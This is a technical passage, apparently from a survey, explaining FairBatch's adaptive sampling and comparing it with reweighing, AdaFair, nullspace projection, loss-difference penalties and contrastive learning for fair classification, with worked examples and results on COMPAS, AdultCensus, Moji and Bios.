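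### One update, worked through

Training a model to completion for every possible λ would take too long. FairBatch instead measures the two losses after each pass through the data (an epoch), while the model is still only partly trained, and moves λ by a fixed step α:

**λ ← λ − α · sign(g − f)**

The sign function gives 1 for a positive number, −1 for a negative one and 0 for zero. If group 0 has the higher loss, g − f is negative and λ goes up. (The sentence after this formula in the paper has the direction backwards, but the proof and the pseudocode agree with the formula.)

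Suppose 1,000 training examples consist of 100 positives from group 0, 400 positives from group 1 and 500 negatives. Sampling starts in proportion to these counts, so λ, the share of group 0's positives in each batch, is 0.10. A batch of 200 contains on average 20 positives from group 0, 80 from group 1 and 100 negatives. Group 0 has the higher loss, and α is 0.01, so the update raises λ to 0.11 and lowers the share of group 1's positives from 0.40 to 0.39. The next batches contain on average 22 positives from group 0, 78 from group 1 and still 100 negatives.

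After this small change, training uses each of group 0's positives 10% more often than before and each of group 1's 2.5% less often. If group 0 still has the higher loss after the next epoch, λ rises to 0.12, and so on. By the time λ reached 0.25, batches would contain 50 positives from each group, and training would use each positive from group 0 four times as often as each one from group 1. If the losses still differed, FairBatch would keep adjusting λ, unlike methods that simply equalise the groups.

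The step size α does not depend on the size of the gap. A large α reaches a suitable mix sooner but overshoots it by more. FairBatch also has no direct counterpart to the adversarial weight, which sets how much accuracy to trade for fairness. To control this trade-off, Roh and colleagues changed the rule so that it updates λ only when the gap exceeds a threshold. Raising the threshold kept more accuracy but left a larger gap.

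### Equalized odds, demographic parity and more groups

For equalized odds, FairBatch uses two adjustable shares, one that divides the sampled positive examples between the groups and one that divides the sampled negative examples. After each epoch, it compares the loss gap between groups among positives with the gap among negatives and adjusts only the share for the larger gap. If the gap is 0.12 for positives and 0.05 for negatives, FairBatch adjusts the positive share and leaves the negative share unchanged until the negative gap becomes the larger one.

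This is a shortcut, because changing the mix of positives also affects the loss on negatives, and an exact gradient would include that effect. Calculating the exact gradient requires the second derivatives of the training loss, which takes a lot of computation for a large model. Roh and colleagues ignore such indirect effects on the grounds that they are usually weaker than the direct one.

With more than two groups, the implementation saves time by comparing each group only with the next one on the list, so small differences can add up. With four groups, if every neighbouring pair differs by 2 points, the first and last could differ by 6. With more than two classes, the implementation adjusts only the class with the largest gap after each epoch. On a dataset with 28 occupations, this would leave the mix for the other 27 unchanged each time.

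For demographic parity, FairBatch instead changes the ratio of positives to negatives within each group. If a group receives too few positive predictions, training uses more of its positive examples and fewer of its negative ones. In the simplest case, where all four combinations of label and group are equally common, demographic parity holds if the error rate in each group is the same for positives as for negatives. The job applicants in the first section's table meet this condition, with error rates of 20% for both positives and negatives in group A and 40% for both in group B. The version for demographic parity would therefore keep the same mix of examples, while the version for equal opportunity would sample qualified applicants from group B more often.

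The appendix gives a more general condition for when the combinations are not equally common. The two groups must have the same share of people who are qualified but rejected, and the same share who are unqualified and rejected. This guarantees demographic parity but can rule out reasonable ways of achieving it. Suppose 80% of group A and 20% of group B are qualified. Only 20% of group A is unqualified, so at most 20% of either group can be unqualified and rejected. Since 80% of group B is unqualified, the model must wrongly accept at least 60% of that group. A model that accepts half of each group and makes errors on 30% of each also satisfies demographic parity, but it fails the condition.

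### What the theory guarantees

Roh and colleagues proved that the method works when there is a single share to adjust, as with equal opportunity. Under certain conditions, the gap |f − g| has no local minimum where the search could get stuck before reaching the best λ. This is because putting more weight on group 0 makes the trained model better on group 0 relative to group 1, so f − g can only fall as λ rises. Each update then brings λ closer to its best value by α, until it is within α. If λ starts at 0.10 and the best value is 0.25, steps of 0.01 bring it within one step of that value after 14 updates.

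The conditions essentially require the weighted training loss to be smooth and curve upwards in every direction around the trained model. Logistic regression usually meets this requirement, but neural networks are not guaranteed to. The proof also assumes that the model trains to completion before each update of λ, whereas FairBatch updates λ after every epoch. The guarantee does not extend to cases with two or more shares to adjust, as for equalized odds and demographic parity.

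Even the best λ may not close the gap. If the features are weak predictors of who in group 0 is qualified, group 0 may have the higher loss even when every positive draw comes from it. The best λ is then at the end of its range, and a gap remains.

Even a gap of zero may not mean equal opportunity, because groups with the same average loss can receive different decisions. The paper's definitions are based on counting errors, but its pseudocode compares average training loss, which for a classifier is normally cross-entropy. Suppose the model gives two qualified people in group 0 a 45% probability each of being qualified, and gives two in group 1 probabilities of 90% and 22.5%. The average loss is 0.80 in both groups, so FairBatch would make no change. With a cut-off of 50%, however, the model rejects both people in group 0 but accepts one in group 1.

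### The original experiments

Most of the experiments used logistic regression on three small tabular datasets: 3,000 synthetic examples, 5,278 criminal records from COMPAS, and 43,131 census records from AdultCensus. Gender was the protected attribute in the two real datasets. Roh and colleagues ran each method ten times and measured the largest distance between a group's rate and the overall rate. With two groups, this distance is smaller than the difference between the groups' rates, by up to half, so these figures are not comparable with TPR gaps in other papers.

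| Fairness aim and dataset | Accuracy, standard | Accuracy, one adversary | Accuracy, FairBatch | Disparity, standard | Disparity, one adversary | Disparity, FairBatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal opportunity, synthetic | 88.5% | 83.7% | 85.5% | 11.5 | 2.6 ± 0.7 | 1.2 ± 0.1 |
| Equal opportunity, COMPAS | 68.1% | 68.3% | 68.1% | 23.9 | 6.7 ± 2.9 | 2.2 ± 0.5 |
| Equal opportunity, AdultCensus | 84.5% | 84.1% | 84.4% | 5.4 | 1.6 ± 0.5 | 1.1 ± 0.3 |
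| Equalized odds, synthetic | 88.5% | 85.7% | 85.6% | 11.5 | 3.0 ± 0.1 | 3.8 ± 0.2 |
| Equalized odds, COMPAS | 68.1% | 68.3% | 68.2% | 23.9 | 8.2 ± 2.7 | 5.2 ± 1.4 |
| Equalized odds, AdultCensus | 84.5% | 84.3% | 84.3% | 5.6 | 3.3 ± 0.2 | 3.6 ± 0.2 |
| Demographic parity, synthetic | 88.5% | 81.2% | 79.4% | 25.7 | 6.3 ± 1.4 | 4.0 ± 0.1 |
| Demographic parity, COMPAS | 68.1% | 68.3% | 68.1% | 19.2 | 5.4 ± 1.9 | 3.6 ± 2.3 |
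| Demographic parity, AdultCensus | 84.5% | 81.5% | 82.3% | 12.5 | 1.8 ± 0.4 | 1.0 ± 0.5 |

FairBatch's results are strongest for equal opportunity. It cut the disparity from 23.9 points to 2.2 on COMPAS with no loss of accuracy, and from 5.4 to 1.1 on AdultCensus with almost no loss. Training with a single adversary left disparities of 6.7 points on COMPAS and 1.6 on AdultCensus, and its COMPAS results varied much more from run to run.

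For equalized odds, the adversary did slightly better than FairBatch on the synthetic and census data, and so did at least one other method on each dataset. For demographic parity, FairBatch lost 9 points of accuracy on the synthetic data. The adversary lost 7 and left a larger disparity, so most of the loss probably comes from requiring demographic parity, because group and label are related in these data.

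The comparison with adversarial training is weaker than it appears in the table, because Roh and colleagues did not test the full method that Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell proposed in 2018. To make training more stable, they removed a term that restricts the direction of the model's updates. They did not report results with the term in place, so its effect on these comparisons is unknown. The experiments also provide little evidence about ensembles, because a logistic regression has no hidden representation, and several adversaries given the same predicted probability have little room to find different features.

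The ± figures seem to show how much the results depend on random choices in training, but not on who was in the test set. The standard model's accuracy on COMPAS varied by only 0.2 points over the ten runs. A new random test set of about 1,056 people would have changed it by about 1.4 points, so all the runs seem to have used the same people. If 100 of those people were women with a positive label, for example, the standard error of their TPR could be as high as 5 points, which is more than the difference between FairBatch and the adversary.

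Each batch took about 1.5 times as long with FairBatch as in ordinary training, but FairBatch often needed fewer epochs, so its total training time was shorter on some datasets and longer on others. In the equal opportunity experiments, it took 3 seconds on COMPAS, compared with 6 for the standard model and 7 for the adversary. On AdultCensus, it took 47 seconds, compared with 23 for the standard model and 32 for the adversary. It was far quicker than AdaFair, which reweights examples in a similar way but trains a series of models.

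Roh and colleagues also tested FairBatch on neural networks by fine-tuning two image classifiers on 23,708 photographs of faces from the UTKFace dataset. Race was the protected attribute, and the task was to predict gender or one of four age bands. On the age task, FairBatch cut the equalized-odds disparity from 31.1 points to 22.0 in one network and from 29.4 to 20.2 in the other. The only other method in this test, which discards examples until all groups are as small as the smallest, cut the disparity further, to 13.9 and 16.8 points. But it also reduced accuracy on the gender task from about 89% to about 60%, while accuracy with FairBatch stayed at 89%.

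### Wrong labels

A group can have a high loss because the model fits it poorly or because many of its labels are wrong. FairBatch draws more examples from the group in either case, so if the labels are wrong, the model trains on more mislabeled examples.

The usual way to deal with wrong labels is to discard the examples with the highest loss, on the assumption that these are the mislabelled ones. On COMPAS, the smallest combination of gender and label also had the highest loss in every epoch, so this rule would mainly discard people who were already under-represented. *Sample Selection for Fair and Robust Training* (Roh, Whang and colleagues, 2021) combines this rule with FairBatch. Its method still selects examples with low loss, but limits how much of each class can come from each group. FairBatch's update sets these limits, and if a group has too few clean examples to fill its share,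 the method gives more weight to the ones it has.

They tested this on synthetic data after flipping 10% of the training labels, choosing them from the group where the errors would do the most damage. The aim was demographic parity:

| Training method | Accuracy | Disparity (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 60.0% | 30.0 |
| Discard high-loss examples | 71.9% | 28.7 |
| FairBatch | 52.6% | 8.2 |
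| Discard, then FairBatch | 70.4% | 6.7 |
| Combined selection | 72.0% | 3.9 |

FairBatch narrowed the disparity, but its accuracy was not much better than random guessing. The combined method had the highest accuracy and the smallest disparity, but it was given the true share of clean labels, which users may not know.

It did less well on real data. With the same kind of corruption on COMPAS, it left a disparity of only 2.4 points, but its accuracy was 52.1%, so close to guessing that the small disparity means little. FR-Train, helped by its clean validation set, reached 59.7% accuracy with a disparity of 4.5 points.

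Errors that fall more heavily on one group also hurt FairBatch in image classification. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Fair Bayesian Data Selection via Generalized Discrepancy Measures*, tested it on three sets of face photographs after corrupting the labels in a way that depended on the protected attribute. Their own method, Fair-BADS, gives every training example its own weight, favouring examples that are consistent with a small reference set of unbiased labels. It fits a separate collection of models for each group and pulls these collections towards a common centre, so that no single group dominates. The table gives averages over three runs at the higher of two levels of corruption, for the version of Fair-BADS that they thought best overall:

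| Dataset | Accuracy, standard | Accuracy, FairBatch | Accuracy, Fair-BADS | Equal opportunity gap, standard | Equal opportunity gap, FairBatch | Equal opportunity gap, Fair-BADS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UTKFace | 77.0% | 72.1% | 78.7% | 29.1 | 29.4 | 30.9 |
| LFW-A | 82.1% | 78.0% | 85.9% | 19.2 | 18.2 | 5.2 |
| FairFace | 65.6% | 62.9% | 66.2% | 40.2 | 35.7 | 35.0 |

FairBatch lost 3 to 5 points of accuracy on all three datasets and narrowed the gap noticeably only on FairFace, as one would expect of a method that equalises losses calculated from biased labels. However, the comparison favours Fair-BADS because only some of the methods used the reference set. When Zhang, Luo and colleagues replaced the reference set with the predictions of an existing image model, Fair-BADS's gap on LFW-A rose from 5.2 to 9.5 points, still well below FairBatch's.

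### Very few examples, and models that memorise

Resampling only repeats existing examples, so it can't add any to a combination of group and class that has none. If the combination has two, the model may memorise them. The four-group version of Bios has 221 rappers, of whom about two are women from outside the wealthy economies. Giving each group a quarter of the draws for this occupation would mean using each of those two women's biographies about 28 times per epoch. The model would soon fit both, and their loss would fall to nearly zero.

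FairBatch would then detect no remaining problem, because it measures losses on the training data. A new biography from the same group might still have a high loss. *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2025) studies this difference between fairness in training and in testing, and finds that it depends on how unequal the group sizes are. Balancing the groups within each batch reduced the unfairness of several existing methods on test data from both COMPAS and AdultCensus.

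A large enough network can memorise its training set, and resampling may then lose its effect on every group. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found that giving some examples more weight changes a deep network early in training, but that the effect fades with each further epoch once the network can classify all its training data correctly. By then the network makes no training errors, so reweighting cannot shift errors from one group to another. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, explained this mathematically and extended the explanation to weights that change during training, the case that applies to FairBatch.

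Byrd and Lipton restored part of the effect with L2 regularization, which penalises large weights, and with batch normalization, which rescales the signals between layers. Dropout, another common way to prevent overfitting, did not help. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) also discusses stopping training before the effect disappears. Each remedy makes fairness depend on a setting that normally serves another purpose. FairBatch's main experiments avoided the problem by using logistic regression, which is too simple to memorise such datasets, and in its image experiments, fine-tuning lasted at most 30 epochs.

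### When the population changes

A model that satisfies demographic parity on its training data can violate it badly on other data. Suppose 80% of group A and 20% of group B are qualified in the training data. A model could accept half of each group by accepting 62.5% of the qualified people and none of the unqualified in group A, and all of the qualified people and 37.5% of the unqualified in group B. In a population where half of each group is qualified, the same model would accept about 31% of group A and 69% of group B, a gap in the opposite direction from the one the adjustment removed in training.

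Roh, Lee and colleagues (2023) measured this problem in *Improving Fair Training under Correlation Shifts*. They trained a model with FairBatch on synthetic data and tested it on data where the relation between group and label was a tenth as strong. The disparity was 10.8 points. When they resampled the training data before training so that the relation was as strong as in the test data, the disparity fell to 0.3 points.

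Adversarial training has the same weakness. When the relation was half as strong in the test data as in the training data, FairBatch left a demographic parity disparity of 4.8 points on the synthetic data and an adversary left 3.2. Resampling the training data before training cut these to 0.3 and 1.7. On COMPAS the improvements were smaller, from 3.8 to 2.7 for FairBatch and from 5.4 to 4.5 for the adversary. Removing the relation from the training data altogether raised FairBatch's disparity on COMPAS to 9.4, because the test data still had half of the relation.

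This remedy requires only a little information about the people on whom the model will be used. For a model trained on census records from the 1990s, 1,000 records from the 2010s gave an estimate of 0.140 for the new difference between the groups' rates of high income, compared with a true figure of 0.147.

Equal opportunity is less vulnerable because it compares people with the same correct label. A change in how many people in each group have that label does not by itself alter the TPR gap. Moji's training data is skewed and its test data is balanced, but that difference alone would not undo equal opportunity achieved in training.

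### Later adaptive methods

FairBatch changes its sampling rates by the same amount whether the gap is large or small. *Mind the Gaps*, a 2025 study of models that predict where people will go next, uses a rule that responds to the size of the difference. As *Mind the Gaps* (2025) describes it, training starts with few users and adds more in small batches, choosing each group with a weight proportional to

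**[accuracy × (number of users so far + 1)]^(−β)**

Suppose the model is 20% accurate for a group with 99 users and 40% accurate for a group with 399, so the products are 20 and 160. A new user is eight times as likely to come from the smaller, less accurate group when β is 1, and equally likely to come from either group when β is 0. The rule adds new people instead of repeating the same ones, so it addresses a shortage that FairBatch cannot, as long as more data is available.

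Other methods weight individual examples without using groups. *LiLAW* (Moturu, Muzammil and colleagues, 2025), which was designed for noisy labels, compares the probability that the model gives to an example's recorded label with the highest probability it gives to any label. An example is easy if the two are equal and high, and hard if the model confidently prefers another label. Three adjustable numbers set how much easy, moderate and hard examples count, and the method updates them using a batch of validation data after every training batch. Moturu and colleagues report better fairness on the census data. The method works without a recorded protected attribute, but it helps a disadvantaged group only if that group's examples happen to receive more useful weights.

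*Fairness-Informed Pareto Optimization* (Tanji, Vaiter and Laguel, January 2026) is the most direct challenge to FairBatch's design. Its method, BADR, also uses bilevel optimization, but gives one weight to each group instead of one to each combination of group and class. The aim is a Pareto efficient model, which means that no group's average loss can fall without another group's rising. Minimising a weighted sum of the groups' losses ensures this. Weights that also depend on the class do not, so FairBatch could produce a model that is worse than necessary for one group with no benefit to any other.

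How much this matters depends on which losses one cares about. By the same reasoning, FairBatch's inner problem is efficient across combinations of group and class, so the loss for qualified women, for example, can't fall unless the loss for some other combination rises. Group weights are also less precise. Suppose the model wrongly accepts many unqualified people in group A and wrongly rejects just as many qualified people in group B. The two groups could have the same average loss, and giving either group more weight would not target the class where its errors occur. FairBatch can draw more unqualified examples from A and more qualified ones from B.

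BADR's outer step is more precise than FairBatch's, which uses only the sign of the gap. BADR estimates how a small change in each weight would affect the chosen fairness measure once the model had adapted, including the indirect effects that FairBatch ignores. This lets it work with almost any smooth measure, but the search is harder. Tanji and colleagues plotted several measures against the weights for two groups and found more than one local minimum. FairBatch's single minimum depends on comparing the same two losses that λ weights, and other measures may have several.

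They tested BADR with logistic regression on 102 datasets from US census surveys and measured individual fairness, which means giving similar people similar predictions. BADR's average unfairness on test data was 0.295, compared with 0.343 when both groups had equal weight and 0.337 for a method that minimises the worst-off group's loss. Accuracy was about 76.3% in all three cases. The proof that BADR converges assumes that the training loss is strongly convex, so it does not cover neural networks either. The comparison did not include FairBatch, so it leaves open whether group weights alone can match FairBatch's results on equal opportunity.

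## Fixed reweighting and the other methods used for comparison

FairBatch changes the mix of examples during training. Fixed reweighting is simpler and sets the mix once, before training, based on the number of examples in each combination of group and label. Papers on adversarial debiasing usually compare against such a method, along with methods that change the loss or the representation instead of the data.

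### Weights calculated from counts

The best-known fixed method is reweighing, by the computer scientists Faisal Kamiran and Toon Calders. Each example gets the weight

**P(group) × P(label) / P(group, label)**

The numerator is the share of the data that a combination of group and label would have if group and label were unrelated, and the denominator is its actual share. In Moji's training data, half the tweets are AAE and half are happy, so the numerator is 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% for every combination. Happy AAE tweets and sad SAE tweets each make up 40% of the data, so they get a weight of 0.25/0.40 = 0.625. The other two combinations each make up 10% and get a weight of 2.5. Each combination then contributes a quarter of the total weight.

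Balanced training makes the groups equally large within each class. *Balancing out Bias* (Han, Baldwin and Cohn, 2021) uses the weight P(label) / (number of groups × P(group, label)). On Moji this gives the same weights as reweighing, because the two groups are equally common. If 70% of the training data came from group A, reweighing would make every class 70% A, and balanced training would make every class 50% A. Neither method changes how common each class is. Some researchers equalise the classes as well, which is risky when some classes are tiny. On Bios, a rapper's biography would then count about 84 times as much as a professor's, before any adjustment for gender.

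Down-sampling achieves the same balance by discarding examples. From Moji's 100,000 training tweets, it keeps 10,000 of each combination, or 40,000 in total. Weighting keeps all the tweets, but unequal weights make averages noisier. By the usual formula for effective sample size, the weighted tweets are equivalent to about 64,000 equally weighted ones, still more than down-sampling keeps.

The main weakness of all these methods is that they ignore the model's errors. The job applicants in the first section's table include 50 people in every combination, so everyone would get a weight of 1 and the TPR gap of 20 points would remain. When Han and colleagues balanced Moji, about two thirds of the gap likewise remained. They then tried overcorrecting, so that AAE tweets made up 40% of the happy class and 60% of the sad class, which corresponds to weights of 0.5 and 3. This cut the remaining gap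 from 21.5 points to 11.3, and accuracy rose slightly. But they chose the 40% target by its results on the test set, so a target chosen in advance might do worse.

They also proposed a gated model, which has one encoder for all examples and an additional one for each group. Unlike the other methods here, it needs a person's group as an input when it makes a prediction. On skewed data, this input lets it reproduce the skew, and on Moji it roughly doubled the gap. But when combined with balanced training, it left a smaller gap than balanced training alone. If the group is unknown, the model can average the outputs of the group encoders.

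### Why weighting and resampling can train differently

Weighting and resampling give the same average loss, so they would lead to the same model if every training step used all the data. With the small batches of stochastic gradient descent, they differ in how much their training steps vary.

*Why resampling outperforms reweighting for correcting sampling bias with stochastic gradients* (An, Ying and Zhu, 2020) shows this with a one-parameter model. The loss has a shallow valley at −1, which depends on group 1, and a deeper one at +1, which depends on group 2. Group 2 should make up 60% of the data but makes up only 10%, so each of its examples gets a weight of 6. The learning rate is 0.5, and each step uses one example.

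Near +1, the gradient for a group 2 example equals the parameter's distance from +1. With weighting, the step is 0.5 × 6 = 3 times that distance, so the parameter overshoots and lands twice as far away on the other side. A parameter that starts at 1.1 goes to 0.8, 1.4, 0.2, 2.6 and then −2.2, which is in the wrong valley. Examples from group 1 then move it gently towards −1, and it stays there.

With resampling, 60% of the draws come from group 2, and each one halves the distance to +1. The average step is 30% of the distance with either method, but weighting makes larger steps less often. In this example, weighting is stable only at learning rates up to 1/3, compared with 2 for resampling.

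The difference should be small on Moji, where the largest weight is 2.5 and Han and colleagues averaged over batches of about 1,000 tweets. On Bios, they found a large difference between two versions of balanced training. Down-sampling gave 79.4% accuracy and a gap of 9.7 points. Weighting used about seven times as many biographies but gave 75.7% accuracy and a gap of 13.9 points.

Noisy steps may not be the whole explanation. Women make up about 15% of surgeons, so even a female surgeon's weight would be only about 3.4. The down-sampled dataset is also puzzlingly small. It had 37,000 of the 257,000 biographies, which is what balancing within occupations would leave if the rarer gender averaged only 7% of each occupation. That is half the share of women among surgeons, and hard to reconcile with a dataset that is close to half women. The down-sampling may therefore have removed more biographies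 than balance required, in which case the two versions did not train on the same mix.

### Weights revised over several rounds

AdaFair (Iosifidis and Ntoutsi, 2019) adapts AdaBoost, which trains a series of very simple models and combines their votes. Each new model gives more weight to the examples that the previous one got wrong. AdaFair adds extra weight for the group that the combined models treat worse. If they wrongly reject 40% of qualified women and 20% of qualified men, the weight of each qualified woman whom the latest model rejected grows by a further 20%. When Iosifidis and Ntoutsi measured this gap for the latest model alone, instead of for all the models so far, the final disparity on census data was 52 points higher. After training, AdaFair keeps the number of models that gives the best combination of small gaps and low error, with each class counting equally. Without equal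 counting, a model that rejected everyone would be 94% accurate and perfectly fair on a census dataset where only 6% of people have high incomes. On that dataset, AdaFair recognised more than 80% of the high earners in both groups, while a competing fairness method recognised fewer than 20%. The original paper covers equalized odds, and *Parity-based Cumulative Fairness-aware Boosting* (2022) extends the method to demographic parity and equal opportunity. AdaFair's main limitation is that it depends on boosting, so it cannot easily be added to an existing neural network.

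Label Bias Correction, introduced by Jiang and Nachum (2019) in *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning*, assumes that the recorded labels are biased but as close to a set of fair labels as a given amount of bias allows. If so, suitable weights make training on the recorded labels equivalent to training on the fair ones, though with a somewhat different mix of people. To find the weights, the method trains a model, measures its unfairness, adjusts one coefficient for each group and trains again. If a group receives too few positive predictions, its coefficient rises. A coefficient of 0.7 gives the group's positive examples twice the weight of its negative ones (0.67 and 0.33). Jiang and Nachum tested four fairness measures on five datasets, and their method had the smallest violation in 15 of the 20 cases. But it could also raise the error rate, which went from 12% to 30%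 for demographic parity on a dataset about crime in US communities. They also relabelled a random fifth of a set of handwritten digits as "2" and ran the method with the constraint that only 10% of the digits should be 2s. Accuracy on the true labels rose from 88.2% to 96.2%, compared with 97.9% when training on the true labels. With real decisions, nobody can check the assumption in this way. If a recorded difference between groups is genuine, the method will treat it as bias and train the model to ignore it.

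### Removing the attribute by projection

Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) works on an already trained model. Ravfogel and colleagues freeze the encoder, train a linear classifier to predict the protected attribute from the representation, and remove the direction the classifier used. They repeat this until no linear classifier does better than guessing, then retrain the model's last layer on the resulting representation.

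Suppose a representation consists of two numbers, and the classifier predicts gender from a score equal to 0.8 times the first plus 0.6 times the second. A person represented by (2, 1) has a score of 2.2. The projection subtracts 2.2 × (0.8, 0.6), which leaves (0.24, −0.32), where the score is zero. Everyone else's score also becomes zero, so all the representations lie on one line and this classifier can no longer tell people apart.

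Another classifier might still be able to predict gender. If the men's average was (0, 0) and the women's was (2, 1), the averages are now (0, 0) and (0.24, −0.32), so position along the line still gives some information about gender. A second projection would remove that information along with everything else, because each projection removes one of the only two dimensions. Real representations have more dimensions. For Bios, Ravfogel and colleagues used 300 classifiers on vectors of 768 numbers.

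Removing the direction between the two averages would have made them equal in a single step. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) tested this on word vectors. One projection protected against linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP, and changed the rest of the space less. In *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022) likewise proved that INLP can remove more directions than necessary when the classifier is a linear regression.

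The protection works only against linear classifiers. On word vectors, 35 rounds reduced a linear classifier's accuracy at predicting gender from 100% to 49.3%, but a small neural network still reached 85.0%. *Shielded Representations* (2023) addresses this by using a neural network's gradients to choose what to remove, so the direction removed can differ between examples.

INLP also loses accuracy when the attribute and the label are closely related, because a direction that predicts one then tends to predict the other. On Moji with an 80/20 skew, Ravfogel and colleagues cut the TPR gap from 45 points to 15, but accuracy fell from 84% to 67%. Fewer rounds would have preserved more accuracy and left a larger gap.

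### Penalising the difference in loss

The loss-difference method adds the gap between groups directly to the training objective. Shen, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Optimising Equal Opportunity Fairness in Model Training*, minimise

**L(y) + λ × (the sum of |L(class, group) − L(class)| over every class and group)**

where L(class, group) is the average loss for one group within a class, and L(class) is the average for the whole class. With two groups, the penalty for each class is simply the difference between the groups' losses.

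The penalty reweights the loss adaptively in each batch. In a typical Moji batch, happy SAE tweets contribute 10% of the ordinary loss and happy AAE tweets 40%. If the SAE tweets have the higher average loss, the penalty changes these shares to 0.10 + λ and 0.40 − λ. At λ = 0.15, both are 0.25, as in balanced training. If the SAE tweets' average loss later falls below that of the AAE tweets, the shares become 0.10 − λ and 0.40 + λ.

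The shares can also become negative, which is impossible in FairBatch because sampling rates can't fall below zero. Shen and colleagues present the unlimited range as an advantage because it gives more control over the trade-off between accuracy and fairness. But at λ = 0.5, the AAE tweets would have a share of −0.10, and training would push the model to perform worse on them.

In rare classes, weights can become negative at a much lower λ. A single example in a batch of 256 has a share of about 0.004, so λ = 0.01 is enough to make its weight negative. This may explain one of the results on Bios. Only raising the weight of the worse-off group left a smaller gap than the full method did. Only lowering the weight of the better-off group left a larger gap than no debiasing, and performance on rare occupations collapsed.

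A second version compares each group's loss with the average over all classes, to reduce differences between classes as well as between groups. It did better on rare occupations. Like FairBatch, both versions can leave groups with different true positive rates even when their average losses are equal.

### Supervised contrastive learning

Contrastive learning trains the encoder by comparing pairs of examples. The 2021 method by Shen and colleagues clusters examples by main-task label but not by protected attribute. Its objective is

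**α × L(y) + β × (class loss − group loss)**

The class loss is low when an example is more similar to others of its class than to the rest of the batch. The group loss works the same way for the protected attribute, but it is subtracted, so training discourages examples from being more similar to others of their group than to the rest of the batch.

The expression in brackets is simpler than it looks. Each of the two losses compares an example with the rest of the batch by means of the same total, so the totals cancel in the subtraction. What remains for each example is

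**(average similarity to its own group − average similarity to its own class) / τ**

where τ is a fixed number called the temperature. If a tweet has an average similarity of 0.5 to tweets with the same race label and 0.9 to tweets with the same sentiment, and τ is 0.5, the result is −0.8.

On Moji, this corrects the skew. For a happy AAE tweet, other happy AAE tweets make up 80% of both the average over happy tweets and the average over AAE tweets, so their effects cancel. The remaining terms pull the tweet towards happy SAE tweets and push it away from sad AAE ones. For a happy SAE tweet, only 20% of each average cancels, so the remaining terms have four times the weight, which is also the ratio between reweighing's weights of 2.5 and 0.625.

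The method needs no second network. Training it on Moji took 1.5 times as long as training the standard model, and far less time than training an orthogonal ensemble. However, each example needs others of its class in the same batch, and a random batch of 256 from Bios would contain less than one rapper on average.

The group loss is essential because, as *Fair Contrastive Learning for Facial Attribute Classification* (2022) shows, an encoder trained on biased data can lower the class loss by learning the protected attribute. *Conditional Supervised Contrastive Learning for Fair Text Classification* (2022) instead aims at equalized odds by reducing information about the attribute among examples with the same label.

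### Recent reweighting methods

*IFFair* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) extends fixed reweighting by choosing weights based on how each training example is estimated to affect each group. It first trains an ordinary model, then uses an influence function to estimate, from the loss's first and second derivatives, how the model would change if one example were removed. If removing an example would lower the disadvantaged group's loss and raise the other group's, the example is a candidate for a lower weight. One version gives all such examples the same reduced weight. The other selects candidates more broadly and sets a separate weight for each, changing the weights as little as possible while reaching a chosen level of improvement. The method then retrains the model with the new weights.

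The tests of both versions used logistic regression on seven datasets and four fairness measures. The version with one shared weight cut the disparity by more than half in 17 of the 28 cases, and the version with separate weights did so in 19. However, the measure called "equality of opportunity" in these tests compares false positive rates, so it differs from the one the adversarial papers report. The method also uses second derivatives, which require a lot of computation for large networks, and its estimates are least certain when the weights change a lot.

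In *FairReweighing*, Xi and Yu (2025) extend reweighing to predictions of continuous quantities, such as how much to lend someone. The original formula counts examples with the same group and label, but an exact loan amount may occur only once, so they replace the counts with estimates of how densely the data lie around each value. This also works for continuous protected attributes such as age. They prove that, under an independence assumption, the weights achieve a general form of equalized odds on the training data, and they report better results than earlier methods for fair regression. For ordinary classification, their method reduces to reweighing.

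### The methods side by side

The table groups the methods by when they act, as Shen and colleagues do in *fairlib*. All of them need protected labels for training, and the third column shows which also need them for prediction. Some experiments include the protected attribute as an ordinary input even when the method doesn't require it.

| Method | When it acts | Protected label needed at use? | What sets its strength |
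|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighing | Before training | No | Nothing; the counts fix the weights |
| Balanced training, by weighting or down-sampling | Before training | No | Nothing, unless the target mix is adjustable |
| IFFair | Between two rounds of training | No | Required gain in fairness and allowed loss of performance |
| Label Bias Correction | Over repeated rounds of training | No | Step size and number of rounds |
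| AdaFair | During training | No | Tolerated gap and number of models kept |
| FairBatch | During training | No | Step size, or the gap that triggers an update |
| One adversary, or a class-aware adversary | During training | No | Adversarial weight λ |
| Plain ensemble | During training | No | λ and number of adversaries |
| Orthogonal ensemble | During training | No | λ, number of adversaries and the orthogonality penalty |
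| Loss-difference method | During training | No | Weight on the difference in loss |
| Supervised contrastive learning | During training | No | β relative to α |
| Gated model | During training | Yes, unless it averages the group encoders | Training mix and how it combines the encoders |
| Iterative nullspace projection | After training | No | Number of projections |

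## How the methods compare on tweets and biographies

Most debiasing methods have a setting that trades accuracy for fairness, such as λ for an adversary or the number of projections for INLP. Reporting one result per method means picking one setting for each, and other settings could give a different ranking. On Moji and Bios, tuning and selection have often changed the results more than the choice of method.

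### Trade-off curves, accuracy allowances and DTO

To draw a trade-off curve, researchers train models with a method at many settings and plot each model's accuracy against its fairness score. They drop every model that another model beats on both measures. The remaining models form the Pareto frontier, which gives the best fairness available at each level of accuracy.

If one method's curve lies above another's everywhere, that method is better, but the curves often cross. The *fairlib* researchers compared supervised contrastive learning with INLP on Bios. Among models with at least 70% accuracy, the fairest INLP model scored about 95 and the fairest contrastive model about 89. Among models with a fairness score of at least 96, however, the contrastive method reached about 53% accuracy and INLP only 49%. (Few people would want an occupation classifier that is wrong half the time, so the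 second comparison matters less.)

An accuracy allowance turns a curve into a single result. Researchers decide how much accuracy they are willing to lose compared with the standard model, usually 5 or 10 percentage points, and pick the fairest model that stays within that limit on the development data. DTO needs no limit, because it combines the two measures. In *fairlib*, the orthogonal ensemble had 75.55% accuracy on Moji and a fairness score of 90.40. It was 24.45 points short of perfect accuracy and 9.60 short of perfect fairness, so its DTO was

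**√(24.45² + 9.60²) = √(597.8 + 92.2) = 26.27**

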